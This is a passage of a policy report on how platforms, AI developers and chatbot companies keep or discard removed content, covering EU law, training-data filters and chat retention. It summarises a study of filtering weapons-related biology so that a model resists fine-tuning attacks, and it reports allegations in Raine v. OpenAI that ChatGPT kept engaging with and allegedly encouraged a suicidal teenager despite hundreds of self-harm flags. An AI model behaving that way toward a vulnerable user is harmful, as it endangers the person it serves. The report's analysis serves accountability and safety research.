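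The company must also secure the copies and ensure they are used only for those two purposes. This resembles a sealed archive that is closed to researchers. It is also of limited use to a war-crimes prosecutor, because the regulation mentions only terrorist offences. An Islamic State execution video might qualify on both grounds, but a video of government soldiers shooting prisoners probably would not.

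Article 6's duty to preserve removed content covers only two kinds of removal: those made under an official order, and those made through the protective measures a company must take once an authority has found it "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two or more final orders in a year. The article does not appear to cover removals that a company makes purely under its own rules. It also appears to exclude files that a filter blocks at upload, since the regulation concerns content that has reached the public.

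Official removal orders are rare compared with companies' own removals. By the end of 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, knew of at least 349 orders from six countries, according to its report on EU Monitor. Facebook alone removed millions of items as terrorist propaganda in one quarter of 2020.

To protect documentation, the regulation exempts material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, and requires an assessment of the material's "true purpose". YouTube's filter failed to identify that purpose in videos from Syria. Companies that use automated tools as protective measures must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight.

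An order from one country can also be overturned in another. The authority where the company is based has 72 hours to review the order, and the user can request a review within 48 hours of learning of the removal. If the authority finds that the order violates the regulation or fundamental rights, the company must restore the content immediately. The regulation therefore requires the company to make sure it can restore anything it removes under such an order.

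### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, covers every kind of illegal content, as well as removals under a platform's own rules. It therefore applies to far more removals than the terrorist content regulation, but it does not impose a general duty on platforms to keep what they remove. It gives users three rights instead.

1. Reasons. The platform must tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, which law or rule it applied and whether it used automation. A bare statement that content "violates our guidelines", like the one Al-Haq received from YouTube, should not be enough.
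2. An internal complaint. Users have at least six months to object, free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone, as Meta did with the Al-Shifa appeal.
3. An outside dispute body. A user can take the case to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision does not bind the platform, although the platform must engage with it in good faith. How well this works depends partly on the company: the Walsroder Zeitung's *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* (2026) reports that TikTok cooperates with one such body while Meta stonewalls.

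The six-month complaint window gives platforms a practical reason to keep removed posts for at least that long. But the DSA does not specify a retention period, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

These rights also belong to the affected user. A user can authorise a nonprofit to act for them, which would help someone who is in hiding or doesn't speak the platform's language. Al-Mutez Billah could not have used this option because he died before YouTube took down his page.

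### What the public database of decisions can support

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection run by the Commission. Each record lists the grounds for the decision, the type of content and restriction, the relevant dates and whether the platform used automation. It does not include the post or any personal data.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million records (about 41 a second) that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted during the database's first 100 days, beginning in September 2023. They compared the platforms on the number of moderation actions, the grounds given, the types of content and restriction, the delays and the use of automation. They also checked the records against the transparency reports that the same companies publish separately.

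The platforms differed substantially in how they moderated, a kind of finding the database was meant to make possible. But a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers attribute the problem both to the platforms, which followed the database's structure only in part, and to the structure itself, which did not fully fit what platforms needed to report.

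The audit also shows that the totals are easy to misread. TikTok supplied more than 60% of the records in an earlier study of the first 60 days. Trujillo and colleagues point out that the study's statistical model of automation pooled all the platforms and therefore largely described TikTok.

Later users of the database had similar problems. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, found 2,949 TikTok records that dated the content January 1, 2000, years before TikTok existed. They excluded X because its data looked suspicious. They also note that more than 99% of records cite a platform's own terms instead of the law, since platforms don't have to determine whether everything they remove is illegal. The number of records marked "illegal" is therefore a poor measure of how much illegal content there was.

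Records that omit the removed content can show that a company contradicts itself or that one platform reports much longer delays than another, but not whether a removal was correct. A record of the mistaken Al-Shifa removal would look just like a record of a correct one. If a platform reported its mistaken removals consistently in the database and its transparency report, a cross-check like that of Trujillo and colleagues would find nothing wrong.

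### What researchers lose without the posts

Truong and colleagues studied how long illegal content stays online and how much its spread would fall if platforms removed it sooner. They used about 512,000 records from 2024 of content that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat had labelled illegal, with 80% of the records coming from YouTube. For each record, they calculated the time between posting and removal. Typical delays ranged from several days to weeks, and some lasted up to a year.

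They found that an exponential curve fits these delays well. If the average delay is τ days, the share of illegal posts still online t days after publication is roughly e^(−t/τ). After one day, 93% of the posts are still online if the average delay is 14 days, and 14% if it is 12 hours.

The team then built a network of 10,006 accounts from real Twitter data and simulated how posts spread through it. Removing illegal content within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, but removing it after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. Most of the platforms typically took that long.

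The simulation also required the share of all posts that are illegal, which can't be calculated from the database. Platforms rarely give researchers the original content, so the simulation used figures from an outside report on Facebook and YouTube comments in Germany, France and Sweden, collected over two weeks in 2023. The report gave the share of comments that later disappeared and the share of those that had been legal. For French YouTube comments, 7.2% disappeared and 12.5% of those were illegal, so about 0.9% of all comments were illegal. The same calculation gives 0.002% for German Facebook comments.

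These estimates differ by a factor of about 450. All of them count a comment as removed no matter who deleted it, so they don't separate comments that users deleted themselves from those that platforms removed to enforce the law. The uncertainty mattered little in this case, because the main results hardly changed when the team varied the share of illegal posts.

The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as attractive as legal ones, because the team had no data on this. That assumption could matter more, since pirated films probably spread faster than the average post and child abuse images probably spread more slowly. Researchers could measure the difference if they had a sample of removed posts with view and share counts for each. The records also leave out illegal posts that platforms never caught, so the measured delays probably make the platforms look faster than they are.

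Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided some of these problems by using a collection of all 375 million public tweets posted on September 21, 2022, each saved ten minutes after publication. They sampled 540,000 of these tweets in eight languages, and three trained native speakers judged whether each tweet was hateful under Twitter's own policy. Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still online.

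Of the hateful tweets, 20.4% were gone, but Twitter did not tell outsiders whether it had removed a tweet or the user had deleted it. Twitter was certainly responsible only when it had suspended the account, which was the case for 8.6% of hateful tweets. Its true removal rate for hateful tweets could therefore be anywhere between 8.6% and 20.4%.

The team learned more by comparing hateful tweets with others. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the estimated difference ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points. People delete ordinary tweets too, so this small difference suggests that most of the missing hateful tweets disappeared for reasons unrelated to hate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because users may delete their hateful tweets more or less often than their other tweets. The team could have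 settled the question with Twitter's own log of removals, linked to the tweets.

Because of the ten-minute gap, the sample also lacks any tweet that Twitter blocked before publication or removed within ten minutes. The audit therefore measures how Twitter treated hate speech that got past its fastest filters.

Because the team had the text of the tweets, it could also study how classifiers go wrong, which is impossible with the EU's records. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best available models scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. The models also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it, much as YouTube confused documentation with propaganda. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the models were much better at selecting tweets for human review than at deciding what to remove.

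This study would be hard to repeat today because Twitter ended free access to its data in early 2023, even for researchers, and Reddit also severely restricted access.

### Whether vetted researchers can obtain removed content

Article 40 of the DSA is meant to help with this problem. It applies to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two routes it offers researchers. The first covers public data, such as a searchable library of public posts. Researchers can't use this route to get removed posts unless they saved them before they were removed, as Tonneau and colleagues did.

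Even public data has been hard to get. X rejects about three quarters of researchers' applications, according to Bruns, a media researcher who posts notes from academic conferences, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data* describes a case that reached a Berlin appeal court after a lower court refused to hear it. The Commission has also fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

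The second route covers data that is not public. A national regulator vets the researchers and then sends the platform a binding request. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or a threat to elections. A prosecutor can't use this route, and a human rights group would first have to qualify as a research organisation.

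*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its examples of data that researchers can request include "archives or repositories documenting moderated content, including accounts". This is the best legal basis for obtaining removed posts themselves. The wording leaves some room for argument, because a list of decisions also documents moderated content. Also, the phrase appears in the regulation's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but don't create duties.

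*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and that companies tend to read the word narrowly, as anonymised and aggregated datasets that they have defined in advance. A platform that wanted to withhold removed posts could use that reading to give researchers a table of removals by country instead of the videos themselves.

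A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request on the grounds that the platform doesn't have the data. The delegated regulation gives "non-existence" as an example of a valid reason. The rules don't require the platform to preserve data while a researcher is applying for it. After the regulator makes its decision, the platform can delay the process. The steps below could all apply to one disputed request.

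| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides whether to send the platform a request | 80 working days, longer if justified |
| The platform asks for a change | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on the change | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

Without extensions or public holidays, this adds up to about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months. If a platform removed a terrorist video on the day of the application and kept it for the required six months, it could delete the video more than a month before the process ended. Researchers usually want to study older removals, which the platform could delete even earlier in the process. A platform could also argue that the limits on using preserved terrorist content forbid research altogether.

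The delegated regulation is stronger on how to share sensitive material safely. A regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where they analyse the data without receiving a copy. The operator must give each researcher a unique identity, limit them to the data covered by the request and keep logs of access. These controls would answer many of platforms' privacy objections. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions, but a regulator should not automatically refuse access because of them.

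### Requests made, granted and refused

In a survey that the Irish regulator published in September 2025, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 applications through this route in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*. By May 19, 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, regulators had received 49. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) says most of these applications sought data from social media platforms on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

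No researcher had obtained access by then, a Commission official confirmed in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Four months later, regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data, according to a September 16 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The ordinary 80-day limit had passed for all 49 applications by about September 10, so regulators must have refused each application, extended its deadline or missed the deadline.

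One refusal is public because the applicants wrote about it. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a data request by two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, who wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules. TikTok had presumably removed some of the reported content.

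They applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened. The Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The Irish regulator refused the request on February 19, 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven criteria:

- The team had not proved its status as researchers, because it submitted documents in a language that is not official in Ireland.
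- It had said too little about its independence from commercial interests.
- It had not sufficiently shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential.
- It had not justified the data and time periods it asked for.
- It had not explained what it would publish and how it would protect personal data.

The refusal leaves the main legal question open because the regulator did not rule that reported or removed content was off limits. Any researcher who wants removed posts will have to raise the question again.

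Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly accept the result. They had treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure, and they now think universities should involve their lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They also argue that citizens would be right to object if researchers received such sensitive data without strict safeguards. But they see a lasting problem for academics, who may be unable to show the data to peer reviewers or to anyone who wants to repeat the study.

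Researchers also have to guess what a platform has kept. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may request data that the catalogues don't list. If the catalogues listed each store of removed content and its retention period, researchers could tell whether an application was worth making.

In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for large AI services. Article 40 applies to search engines, so researchers will be able to request ChatGPT's internal data once the new duties take effect, four months after the designation. But the DSA's complaint system and public database were designed for online platforms, so a ChatGPT user whose conversation is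 flagged may not benefit from either.

### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep logs from "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that police use to assess evidence. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

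The rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2027, for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. The logging duties for hiring and policing systems would already apply under the original timetable, but could still be a year away under the proposed one.

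The AI Act doesn't list social media filters or general-purpose chatbots as high-risk uses, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't ordinarily require logs of what these systems flag. Even for high-risk systems, a log can record times and events without including the material the system judged. An auditor with such a log would face the same limits as a user of the DSA database.

The Act makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a police database. Their logs must include the input that produced a match, the database searched and the people who verified the result. If the system mistakes a passer-by for a suspect, someone can later compare the two faces, which would not be possible with only the time and the match score.

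## Material filtered out of AI training data

AI companies filter the web pages and images they collect for training. People can usually see when a platform has removed their post, but a page rejected from training data stays online and its author isn't told. Nobody appeals, so the company learns about the filter's mistakes only if someone examines the rejected material.

### From web crawl to training set

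Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies as dated snapshots. Developers run the snapshots through a series of filters. The fastest is a blocklist, which rejects any page that contains a forbidden word or comes from a forbidden address. A classifier is slower but scores each page on its whole text, and the developer discards pages whose scores fail to meet a set threshold.

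These filters discard most of the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model of the same name, reports starting with 252.6 billion documents and having 38.7 billion left after the first stage. Most of the rejected pages were too short, too long or mostly symbols. Lists of banned sites and of banned words in web addresses removed 2.3 billion documents, less than 1%. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a later stage, in which a model scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. This stage removes any document that falls below the threshold on any of the four, without separating those that fail only on safety from those that are badly written. It cut one collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

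Few people ever look through the documents that filters remove. The developer has no complaints to answer, and 11 billion documents are a lot to search for mistakes that may not noticeably affect the product. Outsiders usually can't see the documents at all. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to publish their filter scripts or the results. Google's report on its Gemma model, for example, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Sometimes nothing is left to examine, as with Salamandra, another open model, whose team did not keep its original raw data, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

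### What a word blocklist removed from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of text filtered out of training data. It examined C4, a text collection that Google researchers had built from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used to train their T5 model. One of C4's filters rejected every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

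Google's researchers had published the scripts for building C4, though running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues produced a version with the blocklist, which had 365 million documents, and a version without it, which had 395 million. The blocklist had therefore removed about 30 million documents.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (Dodge et al., 2021) examined web pages that a word blocklist had removed from C4, a dataset used to train language models. A random 100,000 of the removed pages were sorted into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages read by hand, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

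The dialect comparison used a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data. The model estimates which variety of English a text is written in, and each document was assigned to the most likely one.

| Variety of English | Share the blocklist removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
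| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates describe how the pages were written and don't identify who wrote them. The model was built on tweets and may misjudge longer texts, but the gap between 42% and 6.2% is too large for slight inaccuracy to explain.

The blocklist accounts for only a small part of the shortage of African American English in C4. By the audit's figures, the dialect's share would have been about 0.1% without the blocklist, instead of 0.07%. Most of the shortage must come from the web itself, the other filters or the way the model classifies text. Someone with only the finished collection could have seen that the dialect was rare, but not whether the blocklist had removed 42% of it or none. Dodge and colleagues could do the audit only because Common Crawl still had the 2019 snapshot and Google had published its filter, which let them rebuild the excluded documents.

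Developers were advised to stop using blocklists and to document what they exclude. Many have since moved to classifiers, but these have biases too. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on pages from 2024 that mentioned people with known genders and origins. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. But a quality filter removed more of the sentences about Western men (44.6%) than about Western women (33.1%). This difference would have been hard to predict without looking at what each filter removed.

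### LAION-5B and the abuse images

LAION-5B was a public list of 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. It contained no images, so developers had to download them from the links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were trained on parts of it.

Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. He searched mainly by comparing hashes with those of known abuse images, and also used classifiers. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'*, he found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside groups confirmed about a third of them. The researchers did not view the images.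 They reported the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the images could be removed (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

LAION withdrew the list on December 19, 2023, and deleted its own copies that it suspected contained links to abuse material. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that European privacy law required immediate deletion of the abuse material. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford advised anyone with a dataset built from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it.

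For the next eight months, LAION offered no version of the list, which was a problem for anyone checking the models trained on it. To find out whether an image generator has memorised a picture, researchers compare its output with the training images. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) discloses that the team used LAION-5B images and deleted them before the discovery. Repeating that work from scratch would have required the withdrawn list.

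The withdrawal mainly affected researchers who followed the rules. Other people still had copies, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, later had to disable one, according to its notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled*. CommonPool, a successor dataset that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, also stayed available. By 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

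The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024. LAION (2024) says it removed the links without opening any of them. In March 2023 it had computed a hash of every image in the original dataset, to stop anyone from swapping in false images later. It compared those hashes with lists from Stanford and two child protection organisations, and removed the 2,236 links that matched. Many of these were probably already dead, so LAION calls the number an upper bound on the known abuse images.

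Along with 2,236 links to illegal images, LAION removed millions of others, mostly to suspected adult content, because publishing a list of only the illegal links would have directed people to the images. The less restrictive of its two new versions leaves out about 65 million links, of which roughly one in 29,000 is illegal. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever is missing without learning which links were illegal.

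Researchers could again study almost all of the original training data after giving their affiliation and agreeing to terms. The old hashes also let them check whether an image has changed since 2023. But they can't use the cleaned list to find out what a model learned from the missing images, and LAION's edits to the list did not change Stable Diffusion. A study of how abuse images affected that model would need help from an organisation allowed to hold them. Tens of millions of the removed links probably led to legal adult content, which researchers who start from the cleaned list can't include.

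Thiel could find the abuse images because LAION had published its list. Developers of closed datasets avoid that kind of scrutiny, and developers have since become less open about their data. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but for a 2024 version it disclosed only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the criticism of LAION may be one reason for such secrecy.

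Releasing a dataset openly can also expose personal information to anyone who downloads it. When Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a public dataset, they found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images were résumés.

### Amazon's reports without sources

Stanford's researchers could tell child protection groups where each image was because LAION-5B consisted of web addresses. Amazon removed suspected images from its AI training data before training its models, but the 1.1 million reports it sent NCMEC about this material in 2025 did not include details about where the images came from, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026).

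Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting system, said Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" about where an image came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without a web address, NCMEC could not get the image taken down, and the police had no leads for finding the child or the offender. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," McNulty said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story.

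In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said the data came from third parties and lacked the details needed for an actionable report. It said it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel. Amazon did not explain how it had obtained the data or why the addresses were missing.

Google and OpenAI also reported possible abuse images from their training data. NCMEC received more than 12,000 training-data reports from companies other than Amazon, and McNulty said these included details she could pass to the police. Amazon says a high percentage of its flags were false positives, and nobody could follow up the rest without the address each image came from. Storing the addresses would have taken almost no space, but someone had to record them when collecting the images.

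### Removing dangerous biology

Some developers now filter training data to remove technical text that could help someone build a weapon. Developers usually train open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can often undo this with a little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it would be harder to make a model help with such requests if it had never been trained on the dangerous material.

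In one study, researchers filtered out relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a language model to draw up a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to reject it. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and rejected everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. With the classifier, they rejected 4.96% in the final stage.

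The filtered models did much worse on questions about sensitive biology, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was over ten times better than safeguards added after training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

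O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". They published two random examples from each of six sources. The classifier had approved all twelve for removal, including a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament that Covid cut short, a news story on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false positive rates, but twelve examples are too few to estimate those rates.

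Withholding the documents offers only limited protection. They came from largely public data, so someone with enough skill could probably use the published code to rebuild much of the collection, much as Dodge and colleagues did with C4.

A developer can remove a lot of harmless text without seeing any effect on standard tests. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers filtered out discussion of AI to study how that discussion affects a model's behaviour. Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the main training data, and they deliberately accepted many false positives. The models trained on the filtered data still did about as well on tests of ability. Such results give developers little reason to check what they removed, but a general test probably would not show that a model had lost most of its examples of a dialect.

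Developers may also regret deleting some of this material. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes less resistant to attacks than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite another study in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising it. A developer that had kept the text could return some of it to the training data.

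### Keeping documents, addresses or a sample

Keeping all the removed text is technically easy. The pages that the blocklist removed from C4 take up about 75 gigabytes when compressed, which would fit on a phone. At the same average size per document, the 11 billion documents rejected in *CuraWeb* would need about 27 terabytes, or a few hard drives. With the full text, an auditor could investigate any question, including ones nobody had thought of when the filter ran. But the collection would include copyrighted work and personal information, and keeping abuse images is mostly illegal.

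A developer could instead keep only the address and hash of each removed item. This works well for pages from Common Crawl, as long as the developer records the snapshot and Common Crawl preserves it. It works less well for images on the live web. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION links it tried were dead. A list of addresses can also be dangerous, because people could use it to find the material. Hashes don't have this problem, and an investigator with a suspicious document can still use them to check whether the filter caught it.

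A random sample of removed documents is the best choice for measuring a filter's mistakes. Judging from the C4 figures, the 100,000 removed documents that Dodge and colleagues sampled would have included about 600 in African American English, enough to notice a problem. To calculate how often the filter removes a dialect, an auditor also needs a sample of the documents it kept, which the developer already has. As with removed videos, though, a random sample is unlikely to include a specific document that an investigator needs.

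For ordinary text, a developer could combine the last two options by keeping a hash, a snapshot reference and the classifier's score for every removed document, plus the full text of a random sample. These records would have been enough for most of the C4 audit. Abuse images need different treatment. The developer should record the address each image came from and include it in its report, since investigators lacked this information in Amazon's case.

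### Why a sealed collection is a target

There is reason to secure the documents that a safety filter removes, even though most are already public, because finding the useful ones among billions of pages takes time and expertise, and a good filter has already picked them out. The dataset of sensitive biology that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with related material and tests, cost over $200,000 to make. They think a shortage of good training text may become the main obstacle for someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge to a filtered model. A thief who stole the removed documents would have that text. Even without training a model, the thief could search the collection and paste the relevant pages into a prompt.

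False positives make the collection less valuable to a thief, who would have to search through harmless documents about topics such as basketball tournaments and oil prices to find the dangerous biology. As filters improve, the collection contains fewer harmless documents and becomes more useful to steal. Storing classifier scores with the documents also helps a thief, who can sort by score and start with the highest. If a developer keeps only a random sample of one in every 1,000 removed documents, a thief gets about 0.1% of the dangerous ones.

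## Flagged and deleted conversations in consumer chatbots

A web page that a developer filters out of its training data usually stays online, where others can still find it. A chatbot conversation, however, was never public, and the company often holds the only full copy, which the user reads through an app. If the user deletes the conversation and the company then erases that copy, nobody can find out what the chatbot wrote.

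When a chatbot company's filter flags a conversation, the company may keep it for much longer than an ordinary one, even if the user wanted it deleted. By contrast, YouTube's filter removed war footage from public view, and some of those videos may now be permanently lost.

### How long the companies keep conversations

When someone deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, it disappears from their history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. But if Anthropic's automated systems flag the conversation as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for business customers. An earlier version of the rules, *Data input controls and audit*, also allowed the company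 to train its safety team's models on flagged consumer chats.

OpenAI also schedules a deleted chat for erasure within 30 days unless the company "must retain it longer for security or legal obligations", according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It gives no maximum retention period for flagged chats.

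The main exception to deletion in Google's Gemini is for chats that a person has reviewed. Google keeps these for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Reviewers read a subset of conversations, some to improve the product and others to deal with violations of Google's terms. If users turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google still stores their chats for 72 hours.

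| Company | After the user deletes a chat | What the company keeps longer | Published maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Erased within 30 days | Chats that its automated systems flag | 2 years for the text, 7 for the scores |
| OpenAI | Erased within 30 days | Chats it needs for security or legal reasons | None |
| Google | Removed from the user's activity | Chats that human reviewers have read | 3 years, with longer exceptions for security and abuse |

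A store of flagged chats leaves out any threats the classifier missed. If a user plans an attack in a chat that isn't flagged and then deletes the chat, it is gone within about a month under a 30-day rule. An auditor could read every flagged chat and count the false positives, but could not tell how many real threats the classifier had missed. Sampling the remaining unflagged chats would help only partly, because people with something to hide are probably more likely to delete theirs.

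Anthropic can keep its scores for five years after deleting the text. They can show how often the system flagged people, and perhaps whether one account kept triggering it. But a high-confidence score can be wrong, as it was for the Al-Shifa video. Old scores are poor evidence against an individual user because nobody can check them without the text.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This gives the user some protection if someone steals the reviewed copies, although people often type their names and other identifying details into their chats. It may also leave no way to find a reviewed copy when a user wants it erased or a family looks for it after a death.

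### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mainly for schoolwork, and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, learned about this from his devices after he died. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August.

Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

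More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50% or lower. If OpenAI had kept only the messages its classifier was most sure about, it would have lost most of this pattern. The classifier also allegedly scored at 0% a photograph Adam uploaded hours before his death, of the means he was about to use. Someone who knew what he had written in the previous months would have understood the picture immediately.

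The complaint presents the scores as findings of OpenAI's own systems. The family's lawyers could also have produced such scores from the saved conversations alone, because OpenAI lets outside developers run text and images through its moderation software. But only OpenAI's records can show what its systems flagged at the time, whether any employee saw the flags, and what the company's rules required that employee to do.

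OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

Both sides rely on the whole conversation, because the family needs the messages in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Adam and OpenAI needs those in which ChatGPT told him to get help. Keeping only the flagged messages could be unfair to either side. Keeping whole conversations is fairer, but it also preserves the homework questions and family troubles of every user whose conversation a classifier flags by mistake.

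Other families are using chat histories in similar ways. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that such families were still in court in San Francisco in December 2026. It is still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

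### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack.

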